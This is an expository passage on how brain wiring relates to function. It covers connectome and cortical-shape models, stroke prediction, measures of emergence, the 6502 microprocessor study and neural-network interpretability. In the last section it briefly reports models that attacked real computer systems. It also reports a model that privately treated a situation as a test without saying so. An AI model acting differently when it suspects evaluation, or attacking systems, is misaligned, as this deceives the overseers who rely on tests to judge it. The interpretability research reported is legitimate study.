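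Two regions with no direct connection can still be active together, as in the three-neuron circuit, because a third region drives both or because one reaches the other through an intermediate region. Among pairs with no direct connection but at least one two-step route, stronger routes went with stronger functional connectivity, at a correlation of 0.29. Nearby regions also tend to be active together. Direct connections and distance together explained 69% of the variation in functional connectivity among the 66 regions and 30% among the 998 patches.

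Honey and colleagues then simulated activity on the measured connections. Among the 66 regions, simulated and real functional connectivity correlated at 0.70 for directly connected pairs but at 0.23 for indirectly connected ones. However, no model could have matched a single recording closely, because even two scans of the same person, compared patch by patch, correlated at only 0.38 to 0.69.

### The shape of the cortex

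In *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023) asked whether the detailed wiring is necessary. They used modes to compare the connectome with the shape of the cortex alone. A drum's modes are the patterns in which it naturally vibrates, and any vibration of the drum is a mixture of them. The sum and the difference of the rates in the two-neuron memory were also modes.

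If three patches of cortex lie in a row and each is linked only to its neighbours, the modes are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Every pattern of activity is a weighted sum of these three. The pattern (5, 2, −1) is twice the first mode plus three times the second, so two modes reproduce it exactly. The pattern (4, 1, 4) is three times the first plus the third.

The modes are ordered by roughness. A mode's roughness is the sum, over all links, of the link's strength times the squared difference between the mode's values at its two ends, divided by the sum of the mode's squared values. The three modes have roughness 0, 1 and 3.

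Adding a long-range connection between the two end patches, twice as strong as the other links, raises the roughness of (1, 0, −1) from 1 to 5, because its ends differ. The roughness of (1, −2, 1) stays at 3, which makes it the second-smoothest mode, so the first two modes are now enough to reproduce (4, 1, 4). Modes based on shape include only the links between neighbours, whereas modes based on the connectome also include long-range ones. If long-range connections shape activity, reproducing it should take fewer connectome modes than shape modes.

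Pang and colleagues tested this with brain scans of 255 people, at rest and during seven tasks. Combinations of ten shape modes correlated with the real activity at 0.38 or higher, and combinations of about 100 modes at 0.80 or higher. The modes of the measured connectome reproduced the activity least accurately. Those of an artificial connectome, in which the chance of a connection simply fell with distance, were nearly as accurate as the shape modes.

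Pang and colleagues also simulated activity as waves that spread across the cortex. With one free parameter, the wave model matched resting activity at least as well as a connectome model with four. In the wave model, a brief pulse to the primary visual cortex split into the two main visual streams, a division that most neuroscientists attribute to specific connections. They concluded that complex connectivity between regions "is not necessary for the emergence of these macroscale dynamics", but did not rule out that it plays a part.

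The model still includes wiring, because the theory assumes that every point connects to those around it, more weakly with distance. The result would make only the connections that depart from this rule unnecessary.

Two sets of critics replied. Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024), in *Eigenmodes of the brain*, thought the connectome had performed worse because of how Pang's team had built it. Streamlines tend to end on the ridges of the cortex rather than in its grooves, and the original connectome did not correct for this. It also recorded only whether a connection existed, not how strong it was. Mansour L. and colleagues rebuilt the connectomes of the same people with these problems reduced. The scores below summarise accuracy across different numbers of modes, where 100% is perfect.

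| Source of the modes | At rest | During tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome of Pang and colleagues | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Connectome of Mansour L. and colleagues | 74.8% | 84.0% |
| Shape of the cortex | 75.5% | 83.1% |

Mansour L. and colleagues found that the advantage of shape modes over the connectome's modes had almost disappeared, and that the connectome's modes captured some of the variation in activity that the shape modes missed.

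Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, doubted that the test revealed much about the brain's shape. They found that the shape modes fitted randomly rotated activity maps about as well as the real ones. Modes from a sphere, and from 100 random lumpy shapes, also fitted the real maps as well as modes from the cortex did. The connectome's modes were no more specific. Activity in these scans is smooth, and a set of modes that starts with smooth patterns will fit almost any smooth map, just as two modes were enough for (5, 2, −1).

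Pang and colleagues had found that their modes did better than a generic set of wave patterns, so the shape modes are not entirely arbitrary. Faskowitz and colleagues themselves found, using two other ways of randomising the maps, that the shape modes fitted real activity better than random activity once they included finer patterns. But a sphere can also pass such a test, so passing it is poor evidence that the folds of the cortex matter.

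Cutting connections is a more direct test because it changes the wiring but not the shape of the cortex. Honey and colleagues cite studies in which surgeons severed the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Immediately afterwards, functional connectivity between the hemispheres almost vanished. Pang's team analysed each hemisphere separately, so its comparison could not have shown how important this bundle is.

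The brain's shape and wiring may be linked rather than competing explanations. According to Monash University's *How the brain's physical shape guides its internal wiring*, Francis Normand, Alex Fornito and James Pang published a model in *Cell* in 2026 that predicts wiring from shape in species from mice to humans. It assumes that connections grow stronger between places that are active together in the brain's natural patterns. If that is right, the connectome already contains much of the information in the shape. Wiring could also influence shape, as in the hypothesis, mentioned by Mansour L. and colleagues, that growing axons pull the cortex into its folds.

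None of these comparisons includes the chemistry that changes gain. Some modellers have added it using brain scans that show the density of a given receptor in each region. In a 2018 model of the effects of LSD, Gustavo Deco and colleagues kept the connectome fixed and raised each region's gain according to its density of the serotonin receptor on which the drug mainly acts. The model reproduced brain activity under LSD better with the real receptor map than with a scrambled one. Similarly, a modulator can change the rhythm of the crab's stomach circuit while the wiring stays the same.

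### Predicting symptoms after a stroke

Strokes can cut connections between regions of the human brain. Thiebaut de Schotten told CNRS News that he came to his view through work on spatial neglect with two patients undergoing brain surgery. Patients with spatial neglect fail to notice half of the visual field. His team attributed the condition to the disconnection of networks between the front and back of the brain, not to damage in an area of cortex.

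A disconnection can be hard to spot on a map of damaged areas. Suppose a skill depends on regions A and B and the bundle between them. One patient loses A, another loses B, and a third loses part of the bundle. The damaged areas do not overlap, so a search for a single area responsible for the skill finds nothing. But a list of each patient's damaged connections would include the one between A and B.

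Thiebaut de Schotten's group has built a tool on this principle, the Disconnectome Symptoms Discoverer. It uses a patient's disconnections to estimate how likely they are to walk, talk or move a paralysed arm a year after the stroke. The group's software compares the damage on an ordinary MRI scan with an atlas of the main human connections, so patients don't need a diffusion scan.

Lia Talozzi and colleagues reported a method for predicting long-term symptoms after a stroke in *Latent disconnectome prediction of long-term cognitive-behavioural symptoms in stroke* (2023). The method predicts 86 psychological test scores and outperformed models based on the size or location of the damage. In a separate group of patients, it explained about a fifth of the variation in semantic fluency, the number of words in a given category that a person can name.

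That is useful to know a year ahead, and it supports the claim that connections matter, but it leaves four fifths of the variation unexplained. The atlas describes typical brains rather than the patient's own and includes errors from tractography.

A related method, lesion network mapping, uses functional connectivity instead. For each patient, researchers look up which regions' activity correlates with that of the damaged spot in healthy people, then look for regions that turn up in most patients with the same symptom. In 2025 and 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues questioned whether the resulting networks are specific to a symptom, and users of the method have replied.

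An invented example shows how specificity could be lost. Here are the correlations of four damaged spots with three regions in healthy people:

| Damaged spot | Region X | Region Y | Region Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose that damage at A or B causes tremor and damage at C or D causes memory loss. The average correlations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for both symptoms. Region X has the highest average for both because it correlates with everything. The averages mostly reflect the general pattern of correlations in healthy brains, even though each one looks like the network behind a symptom.

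The remedy is to compare lesions that cause the symptom with lesions that do not. In the example the difference is zero, so this check would correctly find no specific network. The criticism would not apply to a real network that passed the check and also predicted the symptom in new patients. The dispute does not directly affect the disconnection studies, which use fibre bundles, although they too use an average healthy brain in place of the patient's own.

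### Pessoa's entangled brain

Thiebaut de Schotten and Forkel would replace a list of regions with a list of circuits. In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further and doubts that functions can be assigned to separate parts at all. He argues that regions influence one another so heavily, and regroup so often, that it makes little sense to ask what one of them does by itself. *The embodied brain* cites his earlier remark that, in an extreme case, two networks could consist of exactly the same regions interacting in different ways over time.

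That extreme case is certainly possible. The pair of mutually inhibiting neurons stored a bit at one gain and not at another, and many neurons in the crab's stomach ganglion take part in two rhythms. If regions of the human brain behave like this, a list of the regions active during a task won't identify the function.

*Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* accepts that Pessoa's earlier book, *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, is generally accurate, but criticises it for offering few new insights into the principles of network behaviour or how to quantify it. This criticism is also a serious problem for the stronger claim, because saying that everything interacts predicts nothing until someone measures how strongly each region affects the others.

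Strokes are also a problem for Pessoa. Doctors since Broca have relied on the location of brain damage as a guide to symptoms, which would not work if functions did not belong even roughly to particular regions. Pessoa could answer that a region can be necessary for a function without containing it, as a fuse is necessary for a radio to play. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks speech is located in Broca's area, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to know what each region contributes.

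Physiologists can describe those contributions in the crab, even though the circuit has no fixed function. To do the same for a region of human cortex, they would need to know how it affects other regions in each state of the brain, and tractography and resting correlations do not provide that information.

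## Mathematical measures of emergence

Pessoa's claim that brain regions are too entangled to consider separately would be easier to test with a measure of how much a whole adds to its parts. Several groups have proposed one, but they disagree about what "more than its parts" means, and their measures can give opposite results for systems with only a few states.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published the best-known proposal for measuring emergence in 2013. It is also the first chapter of Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). They ask how much difference a system's present state makes to its next one. A real or imagined experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records what follows. This gives each state an effect distribution, the probabilities of the states that could come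 next. If every state has the same effect distribution, the present state makes no difference to the next one.

Effective information is the average distance between each state's effect distribution and the mean of them all:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / mⱼ)

Here n is the number of states, pᵢⱼ is the chance that state *i* leads to state *j*, and mⱼ is the average of pᵢⱼ over all starting states. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

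Take a system with four states. Three of them move at random among themselves, and the fourth stays put:

| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

1. Each column adds up to 1, so the mean effect distribution gives every state a probability of 1/4.
2. State 1 leads to three states with probability 1/3 each. Its distance from the mean is 3 × 1/3 × log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) = log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. States 2 and 3 have the same distance.
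3. State 4 always leads to itself, so its distance is log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits.
4. The average is (0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

Coarse-graining groups states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, A, and leaves the fourth as B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. The experimenter sets the system to A half the time and to B half the time, so the mean effect distribution is (1/2, 1/2). Each state's effect distribution is log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit from this mean, so the average distance is also 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than for the detailed description, a gain that Hoel and colleagues call causal emergence.

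### Why a coarser description can score higher

A system with n states can score at most log₂ n bits, and it reaches that maximum only if each state always leads to the same next state and no two states lead to the same one. The four-state description scores 0.81 out of a possible 2 bits, or 41%, while the two-state description scores the full 1 bit. Merging states halves the maximum but more than doubles the share of it that the system reaches.

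Noise lowers this share, and so does convergence, when several states lead to the same next state. (Hoel calls convergence "degeneracy", a word biologists use differently.) One of the 2013 examples has convergence but no noise. Its six logic gates each switch on only when both their inputs are on, so many input patterns produce the same output. The gates score 2.43 of a possible 6 bits, but 3 of a possible 3 bits when grouped into three pairs.

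Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares coarse-graining to the codes engineers use to send messages over a noisy line. Suppose a system's four states are symbols, and the line scrambles the first three among themselves. A sender who uses all four symbols can send a 12-bit message in six steps, but it will probably arrive with errors. A sender who groups the first three symbols as A and treats the fourth as B needs twelve steps, but the message arrives without errors. In Hoel's view, large-scale descriptions similarly reduce the effect of noise on the relationships between causes and effects.

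### What the parts predict separately

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to measure emergence from recordings, without intervening in the system. It considers large-scale features that the parts determine at each moment, such as the average activity of a group of neurons. Such a feature is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. A stricter standard requires information that no group of parts up to a chosen size carries.

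A simple example is parity, which is whether the number of active parts is odd or even. Suppose that three neurons are each on or off, and that their parity stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. Everything else is random. Knowing the parity now gives 1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits of information about the parity at the next step. Knowing the states of only one or two neurons gives none, because the total is still equally likely to be odd or even.

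Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because the collective property predicts its own future while no individual neuron predicts anything. If the parity determined whether neuron 1 fired next, they would call it downward causation. A circuit could produce this through ordinary synapses from all three neurons, although it sounds like the influence of wholes on parts that Kim thought redundant or mysterious.

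The full calculation is impractical for large systems, so the team offers a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity gives about another. V is the feature now, V′ is the same feature later, and Xⱼ is the present state of part *j*. A positive Ψ is enough to show emergence, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that carries it. For example, three neurons that always copy one another give 1 − 3 = −2, which could hide emergence elsewhere in the system.

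Rosas and colleagues tried the test on the Game of Life, which Bedau had used to illustrate weak emergence. They set two moving patterns on a collision course in a 15-by-15 grid and ran the game for 1,000 steps. The types of pattern present at the start predicted the types at the end better than the individual cells' contributions did when added together (Ψ = 0.58).

### Processes that predict themselves

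Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's measure, dynamical independence, tests whether a large-scale process can be predicted without information about its parts. A process passes if its own past predicts its future as well as the entire system's past does. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested searching for large-scale variables of this kind.

In the two-neuron memory, the lead of one neuron over the other is a dynamically independent process. Close to the balanced state, anyone who knows the current lead can forecast its future without knowing either firing rate. A single neuron is not dynamically independent, because forecasting neuron 1 also requires knowing what neuron 2 is doing.

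In the four-state system, grouping states 1, 2 and 3 against state 4 also passes. Grouping 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 fails. The system moves from the second group to the first with probability 2/3 if it is in state 3 and never if it is in state 4, so knowing the exact state improves the forecast.

One weakness of dynamical independence as a measure of emergence is that a process can meet it without having any interesting behaviour. *Software in the natural world* (2024) gives the example of pure noise, which can be dynamically independent because nothing predicts it, including the system's parts.

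### Measurements on brains

The most brain-like example in the 2013 paper is a simulation of nine neuron-like units in three groups. The units fire spontaneously at random and respond strongly only when a whole group bursts for two time steps in a row. The system scores 0.59 bits when treated as separate units over single steps, and 3.51 bits when treated as three groups over pairs of steps, with each group inhibited, receptive or bursting. Hoel and colleagues chose these rules, so the simulation shows only that a brain could work this way.

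Rosas and colleagues used recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere in macaques reaching for objects. The large-scale feature was the position of the wrist, which software estimated from the electrodes at each moment. Over eight milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275, and it stayed positive up to about a fifth of a second. Software trained on scrambled wrist positions gave a significantly lower value. This means the electrodes jointly carry information about movement that none carries alone. But each electrode picks up the activity of many neurons, so the movement signal is emergent relative to electrodes and might not be emergent relative to neurons.

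In *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026) applied dynamical independence to recordings from 14 adults, awake and then under propofol, xenon or ketamine. They estimated the activity of 46 cortical regions from 61 scalp electrodes. They then searched for combinations of the 46 signals that could be predicted with as little help as possible from the individual signals, repeating the search 100 times from random starting points.

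The people given propofol or xenon later reported no experiences, apart from one vague report under xenon, but their brain activity scored as more emergent than when they were awake. The people given ketamine reported dreams, and their activity scored as less emergent. These results count against using a measure of emergence as a measure of consciousness, and Milinkovic and colleagues warn against equating the two.

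The spread of the search results fits the reports better. In people who were awake, many of the 100 searches found the same combination of signals. Under propofol and xenon the searches scattered over many different combinations, and under ketamine there was no reliable change. The evidence is thin, because each drug was given to only four or five people and the comparison of scores treats 100 searches of one recording as separate observations. In person-by-person comparisons between the drugs, only xenon and ketamine differed reliably from each other in their effect on the scores, and no two drugs differed reliably in their effect on the scattering.

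### Measurements on wiring

Calculating the effective information of a whole nervous system is impossible in practice. Even if the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* could only be on or off, they would have 2³⁰² possible states, about 8 followed by 90 zeros, and searching through the ways of grouping the neurons would take further computation. Hoel and colleagues accept that an exhaustive calculation is not feasible for real organisms.

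Brennan Klein and Hoel got around this in 2020 by applying the formula to a network's connections. They imagined a walker who steps from node to node, choosing among the outgoing connections in proportion to their strength. Each node is then a state, and its row of the connection matrix, divided by the row's total, is that state's effect distribution. They reported that merging nodes often raises the score in real networks, including biological ones.

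This makes the measure easy to apply to a connectome, but it ignores everything a wiring map leaves out. In the two-neuron memory, a walker on neuron 1 always steps to neuron 2, and one on neuron 2 always steps back. The pair scores 1 bit whether the connections excite or inhibit, regardless of their strength or the gain, and therefore whether or not the pair can store a bit. A higher score after merging could help to identify groups of neurons with similar connections, but it gives little information about their activity.

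### The choice of starting states

Merging the three states simplified the description, but it also changed how often the experimenter set the system to state 4. This happened a quarter of the time in the four-state calculation and half of the time in the two-state calculation, where state 4 is called B.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the large-scale probabilities should follow from the small-scale ones. The experimenter would then choose A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, and the merged system would score 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) = 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed description. Conversely, if the experimenter chooses states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half of the time, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,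 merging can never raise the score when the probabilities match.

Rosas and colleagues object that equal probabilities give weight to things the system never does. If each neuron in the two-neuron memory is either on or off, the pair has four states. When both neurons are on or both are off, one at random ends up on and the other off. Otherwise nothing changes. With all four states equally likely, the pair scores 0.5 bits. Leaving out the two states in which the neurons match, which Hoel's 2016 version allows, raises the score to 1 bit. But the real pair spends almost all its time with one neuron on and the other off. When the states are weighted by how often they occur, the full description also scores 1 bit, so leaving states out no longer raises the score.

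Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) add that an experiment on a merged state may have no definite meaning. Suppose that state 3 now moves to state 4 one time in ten, and otherwise behaves as before. The merged description still scores higher, at 0.89 bits against 0.73. But setting the system to A leads to B 10% of the time if the experimenter happens to choose state 3, and never otherwise. The calculation uses the average, 3.3%, which is not the actual chance for any of the three states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later versions of the measure that also require the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy.

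Hoel replies that the equal probabilities work like a randomised trial, which separates what a treatment does from how often doctors prescribe it. He adds that it seems reasonable to choose them separately at each scale, since nobody measuring how well a light switch controls a bulb would weight the two positions by their number of atoms. *Consilience in Causation* also reports that more than a dozen other measures of causation show causal emergence, and that effective information is the most conservative measure.

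The light-switch argument is a good reason to choose a useful description, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's objection. It justifies asking a different question at the large scale, and the extra 0.19 bits come from that new question.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel changed the theory in a preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), partly to avoid this criticism. The published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), drops the size of the system from the score and keeps only the share of the maximum. The theory now follows a path from the most detailed description to the coarsest useful one and credits each step with whatever it adds, instead of picking a single best scale.

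In the four-state system, the detailed description scores 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 raises it to 1, so the two steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel calls the evenness of such contributions emergent complexity. It is zero when one step adds everything and highest when every step adds the same amount. Here it is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. A brain in which neurons, small groups and whole regions each added something would have high emergent complexity, but Hoel's demonstrations use systems of eight states, and checking every grouping soon becomes impossible in larger systems.

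Hoel stresses that the revised theory can detect emergence even when the large-scale probabilities follow from the small-scale ones. With Aaronson's probabilities, the four-state system's score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits, and the score rises because the detailed description could have carried 2 bits and the merged one only 1. A reductionist could fully accept this result and call the score a measure of how compact the merged description is.

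### What the small scale already fixes

The other objection is that the parts fully determine the whole in these examples. Since a large-scale state is just a label for a set of small-scale states, it is hard to see how it could do anything that they don't. According to *Emergence as the conversion of information*, the reductionist's default position is that large-scale descriptions can only compress, never add information. Joe Dewhurst (2021) concluded that effective information supports emergence only in an epistemic sense, concerning what we can learn from experiments at each scale.

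Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi agreed that the small scale fixes the large one, but used Kim's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If an effect can have only one complete cause, and the large-scale cause scores higher, they thought the small-scale cause should be excluded. The revised theory drops this surprising conclusion and allows several scales to contribute. Hoel now argues from examples such as a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature was necessary for this, whereas the exact positions of the air molecules were only sufficient, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

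This is a fair point about explanation, and Kim could accept it, since the molecules in the room still move the thermostat. The gain may belong to the system or to our knowledge of it, depending on where the noise comes from. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 seem to change at random but actually follow a cycle, 1 to 2 to 3 to 1, that depends on something nobody had measured. The detailed description then scores 2 bits, the merged one still scores 1, and the causal emergence disappears. Models built from connectomes leave out many unmeasured quantities, which probably account for some of their noise. Hoel grants that emergence vanishes if the small scale has neither noise nor convergence, but doubts that many scientific models will ever meet that condition.

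### Where the measures disagree

The table applies each measure to the four-state system, to the version with a hidden cycle, and to the parity of three neurons. For the first two, Ψ is calculated by treating the four states as the on-off combinations of two neurons, with both on in state 4. All starting states are equally likely.

| System | Gain in effective information | Gain in the revised score | Ψ | Dynamically independent? |
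|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states move at random, one stays | 0.19 bits | 0.59 | 0.19 bits | Yes |
| Three states follow a cycle, one stays | −1 bit | 0 | 0.19 bits | Yes |
| Parity of three neurons | 0 bits | 0.35 | 0.53 bits | Yes |

Parity is the purest case of emergence for Rosas and colleagues, but it has no more effective information than the detailed description, since both have 0.53 bits. The hidden cycle removes Hoel's kind of emergence but doesn't affect the other two kinds.

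Effective information and its revision are used to find the level with the most reliable causes and effects. This has little to do with whether the large scale can be derived from the small one, and a comment on Hoel's website, The Intrinsic Perspective, describes causal emergence as neither strong nor weak. Ψ comes closest to Wimsatt's sense of emergence, since a positive value means that the parts together are informative in a way they are not separately. Dynamical independence is nearer to Anderson's idea that each level needs its own research, because it picks out processes that researchers could study without reference to the level below.

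None of these measures tests for weak emergence as Bedau defined it. The parity example has an obvious short cut, as Rosas and colleagues point out, and so do the others in the table. The measures cannot test for strong emergence either, because each requires a large-scale variable that can be computed from the parts, like the position of the macaque's wrist. Nobody knows how to compute what an experience feels like from a recording of neurons.

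## Fully mapped systems: a microprocessor and artificial neural networks

When a model built from a connectome fails, the cause may be a synaptic strength or a peptide that nobody has measured. Engineers know every connection in a microprocessor or an artificial neural network and every number that affects its behavior, and they can rerun it as often as they like. If these systems are still hard to explain, missing data can't be the reason.

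### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, as if it were an animal. A team called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip by removing its casing, photographing the silicon through a microscope, and tracing the circuits with software and by hand, much as connectomics researchers trace neurons. The photographs showed 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches, and another 1,018 were inferred from the rest of the circuit. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so this map was enough to simulate the chip. Jonas and Kording treated running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its three behaviours, but simulated only ten seconds of each game's start-up.

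Students of electrical engineering can learn how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Those parts add numbers, hold them in small stores called registers, or send them back to memory. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are built from logic gates made of a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead to this description.

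The analysis began with an algorithm that sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types according to their connections. One type held stored bits, and two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn "on" into "off" and vice versa. These regularities are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups gave little idea of how it computes. Chips commonly store a bit by joining two inverters in a loop, the silicon equivalent of the two-neuron memory. Someone who knew that could search the wiring for such loops, but the algorithm was not designed to look for them.

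Next they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two, and 186 for only one. No transistor is specialised for a game, though a biologist might be tempted to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

To see how the mistake could arise, suppose one game adds 1 and 2 as it starts up and another adds 1 and 1. In binary, the first sum (01 + 10 = 11) needs no carrying, but the second (01 + 01 = 10) does. If a fault stops the adder from carrying, the first game still gets 3, but the second gets 0. The carrying circuit then seems specific to the second game, although any program that adds 1 and 3 would need it too.

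Other methods found patterns that look familiar from brains:

- **Tuning.** A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, like neurons in the visual system. None of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted is directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably reflected different stages of the game.
- **Correlations.** Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the number that switched on together was far from what independent transistors would produce. Physiologists have found the same in real neurons.
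- **Rhythms.** The average activity of each area of the chip had its own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between areas.** A test of whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the effect in the other direction.
- **Activity of the whole chip.** Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them says little about how the chip processes information.

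### Would better methods work?

The 6502 differs from a brain in several ways, but most of them make it easier to study. It has one kind of part and no randomness, and experimenters can manipulate it however they like. A small team designed it over a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are also noisier and more varied than transistors, and typically have thousands of times as many inputs. Jonas and Kording accept these differences, and add that measuring what single units respond to may make more sense in brains, whose areas are arguably more specialised.

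"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" argues that neuroscientists would fail to understand a microprocessor with their present methods, not that they never could. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. Better theories would have helped too, since a researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Newer methods of data analysis might detect parts within parts, which the standard methods miss.

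The fly's feeding circuit supports this reply. Shiu and colleagues silenced simulated neurons one at a time, much as Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, and most of their predictions about living flies were right. They studied one simple behaviour and already knew the neurons at both ends of the circuit. A chip that uses the same adder for every game is harder to analyse this way than a motor neuron with one function. So the microprocessor study is strong evidence against applying standard methods blindly to large datasets, but weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

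There is a compact explanation of the 6502 microprocessor because its designers had one before they built it, but nobody has one for a network that learns its own connections.

### Knowing every weight

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights. Anyone who has those weights can calculate exactly how the network will label any photograph. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog.

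They think understanding requires a compact description, which may not exist for some tasks. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to avoid losing. People have tried for centuries to condense the board game Go into books of advice, without much success, and any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that would improve play.

Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each on or off, and has learned to answer yes when more than half are on. It may have thousands of weights, but one sentence explains what it does. Now suppose it has instead learned an arbitrary answer, set by coin toss, for each of the 1,048,576 possible input combinations. The weights still determine every answer, but no explanation of the answers could be much shorter than the full list.

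The rules of the Game of Life take two sentences to state, but finding out what the R-pentomino does takes 1,103 steps. Bedau's weak emergence concerns the length of this calculation. The coin-toss network has a long description but needs only a short calculation, whereas a brain could require both a long description and a long calculation.

Lillicrap and Kording expect much of what people know to resemble a long list of facts that no one could work out from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. They also reject the analogy between the brain and a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of events that go back to the animal's birth.

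They allow that an approximate model of how the brain controls eye movements could be both simple and useful, because the task is simple. Brains might also be easier to explain than artificial networks if they are more modular. They leave open whether someone will eventually find a good description of a trained network.

### Attempts to explain trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have been looking for such descriptions by trying to work out which parts of a trained network do what, and how those parts produce its answers. They have far better access than neuroscientists, since they can record and change anything in the network and repeat its training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

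Some of those results suggest that networks find compact solutions by themselves. In "grokking", a network spends a long time apparently memorising its training examples, then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity typically falls as this happens, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised answers with a more compact solution.

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, are harder to understand. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote researchers at Anthropic who traced how one of the company's Claude models produces its answers. The researchers thought that even in fairly simple cases, only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully.

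In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. The team gave urgent reasons for the change, including models that had attacked real computer systems, so the change does not show that full understanding is impossible.

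One newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language without tracing the mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must carry. Applying the method to Claude Opus 4.6, the team found cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Such a description can be very useful even if it doesn't explain how the model arrived at that state.

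Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, is more hopeful about the mechanisms themselves. In 2023 an automated project that he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

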